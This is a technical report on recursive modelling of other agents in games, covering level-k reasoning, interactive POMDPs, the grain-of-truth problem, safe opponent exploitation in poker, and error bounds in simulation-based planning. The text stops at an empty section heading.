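# How recursive modelling of other agents fails: exploitation, simulation error and unwarranted suspicion

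## How agents model one another, and three ways this goes wrong

Recursive social inference is reasoning about what other agents believe, want and will do, including what they infer about oneself. A chess player does it when she asks what her opponent expects her to play. So does a seller who rejects a low bid because he thinks the buyer believes he is desperate. Psychologists study it as theory of mind, game theorists as learning in repeated games, and computer scientists as opponent modelling. An opponent model is an agent's representation of how another agent chooses its actions. The other agent may well be a partner; Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the word "opponent" to early work on competitive games such as chess.

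Those games also show why modelling an opponent is useful. The standard chess program planned against a flawless opponent. Researchers then noticed that real players have blind spots and limited time, and that a program could do better by taking these into account than by assuming perfect play. Such a program plays a best response, which is the strategy that earns the most if its model of the opponent is correct. That condition is easy to forget, and it is hard to meet when the opponent is also modelling the program.

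### Levels of reasoning

Researchers usually describe such reasoning by its depth. A level-0 agent does not model others. A level-1 agent models others as level 0, a level-2 agent models them as level 1, and so on.

A guessing game illustrates the levels. Each player writes down a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A level-0 player picks at random or picks a number that stands out, so we can treat 50 as the typical guess. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses about 33. A level-2 player expects the others to guess 33 and guesses about 22. In general, a level-n player guesses 50 × (2/3)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no player can gain by changing their guess alone.

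Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks a round. The 67 people in the sessions that used two thirds made first guesses that averaged 36.73, so the pooled target was about 24.5.

| Level | Guess | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 14.6 |
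| unlimited | 0 | 24.5 |

A player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have done about as badly as one who did not reason at all. Nobody in these sessions guessed 0 in the first round. The average fell towards 0 from round to round in every two-thirds session, reaching between 3.2 and 16.7 in the fourth and last round, but 0 was still never the best reply to the other players' guesses. If we take the previous round's average as the new starting point, the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps throughout. Nagel thinks a simpler rule explains the movement better, in which people shift their guesses in the direction that would have been better in the previous round.

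Levels are only inferred from the numbers people write down, which cluster around the predicted steps without matching them exactly. Almost half of the first guesses fell near level 1 or level 2. The result also depends on having more than two players. With two, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose, whatever a player believes about the other. In a larger group, the right depth depends on how deep everyone else goes, and an agent can miss as easily by overestimating the others as by underestimating them.

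Papers number the levels differently. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) counts "depth of mentalising" (DoM) from minus one, so its DoM(-1), DoM(0), DoM(1) and DoM(2) are levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 here. Work on teams of language models uses ToM-0, ToM-1 and ToM-2 for levels 0, 1 and 2.

### Beliefs that contain beliefs

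The guessing game has no hidden facts and little time to learn. To handle both, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended a standard tool of planning under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP. An agent in a POMDP cannot see the state of the world directly. It keeps a probability for each possible state, revises these as observations come in, and plans from them. The interactive version adds the other agent to the list of things the agent is unsure about:

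$$b_i \in \Delta(S \times M_j)$$

Here $b_i$ is the belief of agent i, $S$ is the set of states of the physical world, $M_j$ is the set of possible models of agent j, and $\Delta$ is the set of probability distributions over pairs of a state and a model. Some models are crude, such as one in which j acts at random. In others, j has goals and a belief of its own, and the modelling becomes recursive because that belief is a distribution over states of the world and models of i.

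Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. An agent gains 10 for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can instead listen for a growl, which loses it 1, and the growl comes from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Two agents, i and j, play at once, and whenever either opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random. Each can also hear the other's door creak, with 90 per cent accuracy. Nothing j does changes i's payoff directly, but if j has just opened a door, the growls i has heard so far no longer indicate where the tiger is.

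To update its belief, agent i takes each pair of world state and model, works out what a j of that kind would do, and calculates how likely its own observation would be if j had done that. It then moves probability towards the pairs that explain the observation well. Unlike an agent acting alone, i must also work out what j probably heard and revise the belief that each model attributes to j. Suppose i's models together give j an 80 per cent chance of listening and a 10 per cent chance of opening each door. If i hears a creak on the left while listening, the probability that j opened a door rises from 20 to about 70 per cent. Agent i also gives less weight to models that predicted j would listen. An ordinary POMDP cannot make that second change, because it treats j as noise with a fixed rate.

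To choose an action, agent i averages the reward for each option over the states, the models and the actions those models predict. It then adds the discounted value of the beliefs it can expect to hold afterwards, and picks the option with the highest total.

All this takes a lot of computation. Beliefs about beliefs can nest without end, and an agent cannot compute with infinite nesting, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the depth. A level-0 belief covers only the physical world. A level-1 belief covers the world and level-0 models of the other agent, and a belief at level l covers models up to level l − 1. If an agent considers M models at each level, it has to solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

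### When the true opponent is missing

Besides affecting computing time, the cut-off limits a level-2 agent to models of agents at level 1 or below. If the other agent is at level 2 or above, none of these models describes it, and more observation can't add one that does.

Letting the agent model its equals does not fix this if each player simply runs the other's program to see what it will do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the result: player 1 simulates player 2, who is simulating player 1, and so on, so neither ever moves. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the obstacle to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, which also depend on self-reference. Alon and colleagues conclude that in practice deeper agents can manipulate shallower ones. Collecting more data does not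 help a shallower agent if its depth stays the same.

Bayes's rule moves probability only among the hypotheses a learner started with, so a hypothesis that began at zero stays at zero. When the truth is missing, a Bayesian learner drifts towards whichever wrong hypotheses have fitted best so far. It may become very confident in them, and nothing in the calculation shows that the truth is missing.

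Game theorists call the missing condition a grain of truth, meaning that each player's prior gives some positive probability to what the other players really do. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if this condition holds in an infinitely repeated game, and every player responds optimally to its beliefs, then play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The condition is very demanding. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example where it holds. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, and each considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect for good". The best reply to any belief over that set is also in the set, so each player's hypotheses include what the other will do. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's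 last move, the best reply is no longer in the set, so each player ends up using a strategy the other has not considered.

This problem is not limited to the example. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in many infinitely repeated games, players who optimise against suitably diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) illustrates this with two players who repeatedly choose heads or tails. Each is sure that the other is in effect tossing a biased coin, and sets out to learn the bias. But a player who is learning the bias and responding to it changes its behaviour as the record grows, which a coin does not do. Each player therefore wrongly takes itself to be the more sophisticated of the two.

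The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The evil twin of any fixed rule for playing the game is a second rule that works out the first rule's next move and shows the side of the coin that beats it. A player who thought the twin possible, met it and learned to predict it would give up the original rule. So if a player's beliefs include a twin for every strategy its opponent expects it to use, none of those strategies can be optimal, and the player will use one its opponent does not expect. A modeller can avoid this result by narrowing the player's beliefs, but that builds part of the answer into the assumptions. The theorem still holds if the players settle for nearly optimal play or are allowed to randomise.

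A wrong hypothesis about a player's strategy can still forecast well, so a player who uses an unexpected strategy is not necessarily unpredictable. But Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, describe very simple games in which prediction fails too. When players in these games lack some of the relevant information, rational players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever their prior beliefs and however far ahead they look.

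The problem has a theoretical solution. In 2016, Leike and colleagues gave the players access to a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about the probability that a program will produce a given output, even when that program consults the oracle itself. It avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability in the question is exactly right. The oracle makes it possible to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs over the class. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, write that it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supply a proof that does. The strategies are only "limit-computable", which means a program can produce a series of answers that approach the right one but cannot determine how close it has come. I-POMDP agents and language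 models do not have access to a reflective oracle.

Even a grain of truth may not be enough when the agent also has to learn the rules of its environment. Leike and colleagues point out that if one wrong action can do permanent damage, an optimal Bayesian agent avoids the actions it believes are dangerous, and so never gathers the evidence that would correct a mistaken prior. An agent that starts out too wary of a harmless partner could stay that way for the same reason.

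### Three failures and what they resemble

Exploitation is gaining at another agent's expense by using a model of how it reasons or learns. A poker player who wins because of better cards is not exploiting anyone, since the win doesn't require modelling the opponent. A driver who correctly predicts that the other car will yield does use such a model, but the prediction saves time for both. In the ultimatum-game experiments, the sender exploits the receiver by shaping its offers so that the receiver will mistake it for a random sender. The sender's gain depends on knowing how the receiver thinks, and the receiver ends up worse off because of it. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, players are expected to exploit each other, so the term does not always imply blame. Exploitation becomes a failure mainly in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly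 conflict, and where the victim may have good reason to stop cooperating.

Simulation error is the gap between what an agent's model predicts another agent will do and what that agent does. The error lies in confidence that the facts do not support, so a surprising move is not enough to establish it. If a partner chooses left or right by tossing a coin, the best possible forecast is 50 per cent each, and Nachbar counts a forecast of a randomising player as accurate when it gets the probabilities right, whatever move then comes up. Simulation error can also stay hidden for a long time. A player can predict every move that occurs and still be quite wrong about how the other would respond to a move nobody has tried, which is a problem for an agent that uses its model to plan something new.

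Adversarial modelling is treating another agent as strategic and hostile when the evidence does not warrant it. It differs from prudence. A prudent agent takes limited precautions against something it considers possible, and relaxes if nothing happens. A person can lock the door without thinking the neighbours are thieves, and the old chess programs prepared for a perfect adversary without any evidence that they faced one. An agent that models adversarially has concluded that the other is hostile, and it interprets later behaviour in that light. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. Alon and colleagues give shallow agents an alarm that goes off when a partner's behaviour does not fit any model they have, after which they may refuse to go on playing. This is a sensible defence against an opponent that reasons more deeply, but if the alarm is too sensitive, the agents see deception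 where there is none. Alon and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for suspicious and conspiratorial thinking in people.

### Four kinds of constraint

The remedies researchers have tried all limit recursive modelling, some by capping the depth of reasoning an agent attributes to others. In the guessing game, an agent that assumed nobody reasoned beyond level 1 would have come within about two points of the target. But as described above, any cap leaves the agent unable to model those who reason beyond it.

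Others limit the trust an agent puts in its model. Poker programs do this when they mix a best response to an estimated opponent with a safer strategy. Exploitability measures the risk that remains, as the amount a strategy can lose, compared with the safest strategy, against the opponent most damaging to it. An agent that hedges this way gives up some winnings when its model is right.

A limit on using the model against others' interests is the hardest to state. It makes little sense in a game of pure conflict, and in a mixed-motive game someone has to decide what the other agent's interests are and how much of an advantage is fair. The remaining kind of limit makes an agent slower to infer hostility, usually by requiring more evidence before it retaliates or withdraws. The threshold has to be low enough to catch deceivers but high enough that an accident doesn't end cooperation.

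This report uses its own grouping of failures and constraints, which differs from those in earlier catalogues. Albrecht and Stone classify work in the field by modelling method, with recursive reasoning as one of seven, and by the assumptions each method makes about the agent it models. David Manheim's 2019 paper on multi-agent failure modes lists ways optimising systems can defeat one another's goals, such as accidental steering and co-opting another system's objective. Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in their 2025 report on multi-agent risks from advanced AI, classify failures by outcome, as miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Misjudging a partner can lead to miscoordination or conflict, depending on the game.

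## Poker: playing to beat an estimated opponent

In a game of pure conflict, an agent has no obligations to its opponent, so the question is how far it can trust its model of that opponent. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example of this problem.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. This is the Nash equilibrium strategy and the safest way to play, but it gains nothing on average from a weak opponent. Suppose the player estimates from watching an opponent that she plays rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so at one point per win or loss, always playing paper gains an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round. No other strategy gains more against that mix. But if the opponent switches to always playing scissors, a player who sticks with paper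 loses a point every round.

The player can hedge by playing paper with probability w and picking at random otherwise. Random play earns 0 on average whatever the opponent does, so the player gains 0.1w a round if the model is right and loses w if the opponent switches to scissors. At w = 0.2, the gain is 0.02 and the loss is 0.2. The loss is ten times the gain whatever w is, so the bet loses on average if the chance of such a switch is above one in eleven.

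A slightly wrong model does much less harm. If the opponent actually plays rock 38 per cent of the time and scissors 32, paper still earns 0.06. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove more generally that if the estimated probability of each opposing strategy is off by less than δ, the expected payoff changes by less than MNδ, where M is the largest payoff and N the number of strategies. This bound is less reassuring in poker, where N is very large because each strategy is a complete plan for every possible hand, or when an agent plans through a long simulated sequence, because small errors can build up.

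### Best responses to poker programs

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the damage in two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, five public cards appear in stages, and bet sizes are fixed. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, too many to compute a best response, so they used a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical.

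To model a program, the researchers typically watched it play 5 million hands against a trivial opponent that called and raised with equal probability, which led the program into a wide range of situations. They counted how often it folded, called or raised in each situation of the simplified game, and took those frequencies as its strategy. Where they had no observations, they assumed it called. They then computed a best response to the model and played it in the full game against the modelled program and seven others.

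They did this for seven targets. Five were built to play near equilibrium, and the other two, A60 and A80, were failed experiments with large weaknesses. Results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. The best responses beat every target. One won 137 from PsOpti4, a program sold commercially, where the previous best was 75, and another won 2,170 from A60.

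The best responses did badly against opponents other than their targets. The response to A60 lost to all seven other programs, by 472 on average. A60 is a poor program, which a near-equilibrium player called CFR5 beat by 93, yet every best response aimed at another target lost to it. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, but the response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30 per cent less than the response to S1239 did. The simulation error came from using a response against an opponent it was not built for. More data would not have helped much, since the models were already good enough for the responses to beat their targets.

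### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues' remedy begins with an agent that knows an old version of a program and is about to meet a new one. It might expect the new version to play 75 per cent of hands as before and the rest in some unknown way. The agent can turn this expectation into a modified game:

1. Before each hand, a hidden lottery decides how the opponent will play it.
2. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand.
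3. Otherwise, the opponent may play whatever does best against the agent.
4. The agent cannot see the result of the lottery, and computes an equilibrium of this modified game.

The agent's strategy in that equilibrium is the restricted Nash response. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

This does better than the simple hedge because the free opponent looks for the weaknesses that the agent's deviation creates, and the agent can cover some of them. In the rock-paper-scissors example, when p is between about 0.83 and 0.95, the restricted response is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock the rest. If the model is right, this earns 0.067 a round, the same as the simple hedge at w = 2/3. But its worst loss is 0.33 a round instead of 0.67, because rock beats the scissors that an opponent would use to punish paper. Below 0.83,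 the free opponent can bring the overall mix of moves the agent faces back to equal thirds, and the agent does best to play at random.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy earns more against the model than the agent's strategy without also being more exploitable. If one did, it would also earn more in the modified game, so the agent's strategy would not have been part of an equilibrium.

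In some games, a player can't exploit a belief about the opponent without risking more if the belief is wrong. In matching pennies, a two-move game, a player who completely trusts a correct belief earns 1, while one who tosses a coin earns 0. If the belief is wrong, the trusting player falls 2 short of the best achievable payoff and the coin-tosser falls 1 short. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy in between avoids this tradeoff. Any strategy that falls at most 1 − λ short when the belief is right has a worst-case shortfall of at least 1 + λ when it is wrong.

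For each target, Johanson and colleagues chose a p that kept the response's exploitability near 100 in the simplified game. The table compares both kinds of response with CFR5, and the "others" columns give the average against the seven programs the response was not aimed at.

| Target | Best response, against target | Best response, against others | Restricted response, against target | Restricted response, against others | CFR5, against target |
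|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 | 17 |

The safety gave up very little of the available winnings against the three S programs but a large share against the weakest ones. The restricted response to A60 gave up almost three quarters, though it still won six times as much from A60 as CFR5 did. All seven restricted responses lost to CFR5, by between 11 and 45.

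Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, computed the exact trade-off between gain and exploitability in Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game that a computer can search completely. With a perfect model of an opponent that called too often, a restricted response at p = 0.5 kept 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability. The trade-off differed a lot between opponents, and against one that deviated only mildly from equilibrium, a low-risk response could win almost nothing.

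Johanson and colleagues also tested an adaptive player that held four of the responses and learned which to use during a 1,000-hand match. Its opponents were two programs from a 2006 competition that had not been used in the modelling. With restricted responses, the player won more than the near-equilibrium program did against them, but it did poorly with plain best responses. This test is more realistic because an agent will rarely have a model of the exact opponent it meets.

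### Teaching a false model

The opponents so far haven't tried to mislead the agent. But an opponent that knows how the agent learns can choose its play to control what the agent learns about it, which means it reasons at least one level deeper than the agent.

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can lose very little while teaching the agent to expect a pattern that the opponent will later abandon. If the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, against an agent that always plays paper, it loses an average of 0.1 points a round, or about 10 points over a hundred rounds. Ten rounds of scissors win that back. The agent will notice the change eventually, but the opponent may be able to predict when. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, give the example of fictitious play, a learning rule that records how often the opponent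 has made each move and plays the best response to those frequencies. After 40 rocks, 30 papers and 30 scissors it plays paper, and it keeps playing paper through five straight rounds of scissors. At that point rock looks just as good. The opponent can do the same calculation and be ready to switch to paper when the agent switches to rock.

In the poker version that Ganzfried and Sun describe, an opponent begins very cautiously, waits for the agent to start exploiting that caution, and then turns aggressive. They point out that this can happen without planning, because a player dealt a run of bad cards will look cautious and may only later notice that impression and take advantage of it. The agent learns the same false model either way, so looking for an intention to deceive would not always protect it.

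Most of the poker research tries to limit how much a player can lose by acting on a false model of the opponent, rather than relying on an alarm like the one Alon and colleagues propose.

### Risking what the opponent has given away

A fixed limit on exploitability has a drawback in a long match. An opponent that has found the weakness can take the full amount every round, while the agent keeps to a strategy that isn't working. McCracken and Bowling let the limit move with the results:

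$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + f(t+1) + V_t - r^*$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the most the agent may risk in round t, $r^*$ is the payoff it could guarantee by playing safe, and $V_t$ is the expected payoff of its chosen strategy against the move the opponent actually made. This limit grows when the opponent's move favours the agent and shrinks when it doesn't. The term $f$ adds a small amount to the limit whatever the opponent does. This amount shrinks over time and is 1/t in rock-paper-scissors.

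The agent therefore starts with an allowance of 1 and may play paper outright. If the opponent plays rock, the allowance rises to 1 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5, and the agent can play any strategy in the next round. If the opponent plays scissors, the allowance falls to 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.5. An opponent that always finds the most damaging move can hold the allowance to 1/t in round t, so the total expected loss over a thousand rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. The average loss per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

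McCracken and Bowling tested the safety rule on the 24 opponent-modelling programs from the first international rock-paper-scissors programming competition. Each program played 1,000 games against every other entrant, with and without the rule. Fifteen of the 24 improved significantly with the rule, and none became significantly worse. The weakest, Peterbot, went from −19,674 points to 101. The strongest, Iocaine Powder, went from 4,123 to 4,116. RussRocker4, a program in the middle, lost to Iocaine Powder by 519 points without the rule and by 14 with it, while its large wins against weak programs stayed about the same.

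The rule guarantees that the agent will do about as well as safe play, but not that it will do as well as its own model would have done. In two match-ups, a program did much worse with the rule than without it. Knucklehead's winnings from Peterbot, for instance, fell from 803 to 279. McCracken and Bowling compare the method to insurance, which seems fair, since it made bad modellers mediocre and mediocre ones good but did very little for the best.

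*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) uses a stricter rule, under which the agent risks only what it has already gained, in expectation, from the opponent's mistakes. The opponent therefore cannot profit on average from teaching the agent a false model, because it must make real mistakes to do so and can win back no more than those mistakes lost.

An agent that risks only what it has gained from its opponent's mistakes can never start exploiting anyone in rock-paper-scissors, because random play earns an average of exactly 0 against every move. In poker, some mistakes cost the opponent chips even against an equilibrium player. CFR5, which approximates an equilibrium, won from all seven of Johanson and colleagues' target opponents without modelling any of them.

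These guarantees require that the game have two players with exactly opposed interests, and that the agent know the value of the game and a strategy that secures it. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that such knowledge is realistic only in small games, since the best programs for no-limit hold'em rely on approximate equilibria. They replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent has, which gives a lower but usable floor. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly relaxes the standard, requiring only that exploiting an opponent not make the agent more exploitable.

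The agent also has to know what the opponent did. Poker players often fold without showing their cards, so it may be unclear whether a fold was a mistake. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) says that opponent modelling in such games has had quite limited success so far. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) avoids the problem by setting a guaranteed minimum expected payoff in advance. Every strategy the agent uses, including those it uses only to gather information, must have a worst-case expected payoff within a set margin of a known safe strategy's. Misreading the hidden cards can then reduce the agent's winnings but cannot lower the guaranteed minimum.

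McCracken and Bowling warn that their proof fails when a move affects more than the immediate payoff, for instance by changing the situation in the next round. All of these guarantees concern expected payoffs, so an agent can still lose money through bad luck.

### Checking a response before playing it

Li and Huang's method, from July 2026, checks a strategy's safety after the strategy is finished. An agent can compute how exploitable the strategy is without using the opponent model, so an error in the model cannot affect the result.

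The agent begins with an equilibrium strategy and counts what the opponent does in twelve kinds of situation, such as holding a pair and facing a raise. For each action it keeps a confidence interval that stays valid however often the agent checks it. It treats a deviation as real only when the whole interval lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, and then models the smallest deviation that the interval allows. It computes a restricted response to this cautious model. Before playing that response, the agent searches the entire game for the opponent strategy that would win the most against it. If the expected loss to that strategy is above 0.15 chips a hand, in a game where the ante is one chip, the agent discards the response and tries a lower p.

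Li and Huang compared five methods against 24 scripted opponents in 800-hand matches of Leduc hold'em. The gains are averages over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
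| Certified response | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Equilibrium until test bets prove profitable | 0.034 | not certified |

The half-and-half method, the simple hedge from the start of this section, exceeded the budget by a factor of more than thirteen. The fixed restricted response won almost as much as the certified one and also stayed within budget, but only because p = 0.5 happened to suit these opponents. On a subset of six opponents, exploitability reached 0.248 with p = 0.7. The main benefit of certification is therefore that the agent knows its risk beforehand. The certified response won less than a fifth of what was available.

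Li and Huang also tested the certified agent against a deceptive opponent, which made obvious mistakes until the agent began to exploit them and then played the most damaging strategy it could. The certified agent lost 0.009 chips a hand overall. The same agent without a budget lost 1.25, and as much as 3.24 on single hands. In 36,000 hands of such tests across three games, the expected loss never exceeded the certified amount by more than a small numerical tolerance.

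This much caution makes the agent slow. It needs around a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10, and an 800-hand match supplies 40 to 155 for each kind of situation. Among twelve opponents whose mistakes were small and spread out, the agent found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a perfect exploiter. The agent won nothing from them in 800 hands, because the blunders came up too rarely for it to confirm them.

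The certificate also requires searching the whole game. That takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc, but full-size poker is far too large to search completely. Li and Huang leave a version based on approximate search to future work.

### More players and mixed motives

These methods all measure risk relative to the value of a two-player zero-sum game. In such a game, an opponent can hurt the agent only by helping itself, so an equilibrium strategy also guarantees the best worst-case payoff. This no longer holds with more than two players or when the players' interests partly align.

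*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses the game of chicken as an example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, both get −10. In one of the game's equilibria, each driver swerves 90 per cent of the time and expects −0.1. But a driver who plays this way against someone who always drives straight expects −1.9. Always swerving guarantees at least −1, so this equilibrium strategy is not the safest one.

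Ganzfried's safe equilibrium is a compromise between treating an opponent as hostile and treating it as self-interested. The agent assumes that, with probability ε, the opponent tries to hurt it, and that otherwise the opponent plays in its own interest. It then plays its best response to that mixture. In the game of chicken, the agent swerves 90 per cent of the time if ε is below 0.1. If ε is above 0.1, it always swerves, because driving straight is worse on average than swerving once the other driver is more than 10 per cent likely to drive straight too.

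In a second example, a defender chooses which of three targets to guard. For ε up to 0.314, the defender can keep to an equilibrium strategy whose worst case is an expected payoff of −3.06. Between 0.314 and 0.569, it uses an intermediate strategy with a worst case of −1.77. Above 0.569, it uses the safest strategy, with a worst case of −0.96.

Ganzfried stresses that an "irrational" opponent need not be stupid. It may value the outcomes differently than the agent thinks, or follow a different equilibrium. *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control* (2024) adds opponents who don't know the game well or make errors. If the agent has an opponent model, it can replace the assumed hostile behaviour with that model, which extends restricted Nash response to games of this kind.

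Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists, and that finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. But a safe equilibrium offers weaker protection than the poker methods. The agent has to supply ε itself, and if it guesses too low, nothing limits the loss to a chosen budget. With several opponents, the definition assumes that each one does its damage while taking the others' strategies as given, so it does not cover a coordinated attack. In the version with an opponent model, the free part of the opponent's play serves the opponent's own interest. In a zero-sum game, that play also hurts the agent most, but in other games it may not.

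A guaranteed minimum can also be a poor defence against exploitation. A driver who always swerves never gets less than −1, but an opponent who learns this can drive straight and gain 1 at every meeting. None of these methods counts the other player's losses, so in a mixed-motive game an agent could exploit a partner while staying within its risk budget.

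## Planning with an imagined opponent: how small errors grow

A poker program can compute a reply to its opponent's whole strategy if the game is small enough. In larger games, an agent usually plans by simulation. It considers a move, uses its opponent model to predict the reply, works out the resulting position, and repeats this for several more moves. It then does the same for other first moves and plays the first move that led to the best result. The agent also needs a model of the environment, which predicts what happens once both sides have moved. In chess, this model is just the rules, but a robot has to learn one.

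Each predicted reply determines the position from which the agent makes its next prediction, so errors carry forward. If a model predicts the right reply 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-step sequence right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Real errors are often not independent. A model that mispredicts every reply from one opponent in twenty and predicts the others perfectly gets 95 per cent of sequences right. But one wrong prediction can also make another more likely, because it takes the simulation into positions that the real opponent would have avoided and that the model has no data on.

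### The simulation lemma

A wrong prediction only matters if it changes how much a plan seems to be worth. The standard result about this is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

$$|V_s^{\pi} - \hat{V}_s^{\pi}| \le N\epsilon_R + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma N^2 \epsilon_T$$

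Here π is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. $V_s^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π in the real environment, and $\hat{V}_s^{\pi}$ is the total its model predicts. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ is also between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. N stands for 1/(1 − γ). $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the predicted immediate reward, and $\epsilon_T$ is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, measured in the L1 norm:

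$$\sum_{s'} |P^{\pi}(s' \mid s) - \hat{P}^{\pi}(s' \mid s)| \le \epsilon_T \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } \pi$$

$P^{\pi}(s' \mid s)$ is the real probability of moving from s to s′ under π, and $\hat{P}^{\pi}(s' \mid s)$ is the model's estimate. If a model shifts 5 per cent of the probability from the right states to wrong ones, $\epsilon_T$ is 0.1, because the sum includes both the 5 per cent missing from the right states and the 5 per cent added to the wrong ones.

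The lemma is about one agent in a fixed environment. It also covers an opponent that follows a fixed rule, because the agent can treat the opponent's replies as part of the environment. An opponent model that misplaces 5 per cent of the probability of those replies adds at most 0.1 to $\epsilon_T$. If the replies affect immediate rewards, the model's error also adds to $\epsilon_R$. The lemma does not cover an opponent that learns during play.

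The bound grows with the square of N, where N is roughly the number of future steps that matter and also the largest possible total reward. It grows this way because the model can be wrong at each of those steps, and each error may distort the estimate of all the reward still to come. The table shows the effect for $\epsilon_T$ = 0.1 and perfectly predicted rewards.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible total reward | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
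|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83 |

The original bound in the last row is useless, since no error can exceed 100. As Lobel and Parr explain, the usual proof lets the model misplace another 5 per cent of the probability at every step, even when there is none left to misplace. They instead calculate how much the real and simulated distributions must still overlap after t steps, which is at least $(1 - \epsilon_T/2)^t$. After ten steps this is again 60 per cent, but now as a guaranteed minimum that does not depend on errors being independent. The resulting bound is

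$$|V_s^{\pi} - \hat{V}_s^{\pi}| \le N - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma+\gamma\epsilon_T/2}$$

They prove that this is the smallest bound possible, using an example with one state that gives a reward of 1 forever and another that gives nothing. To apply this to a partner, suppose the partner always cooperates, which gives the agent 1 every round, but the agent's model gives the partner a 5 per cent chance each round of stopping for good. At γ = 0.99, the partnership is worth 100, but the agent values it at about 17 because the model repeats this small suspicion at every simulated step. The agent would therefore leave for any alternative it valued more highly than that.

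### Planning finds the model's mistakes

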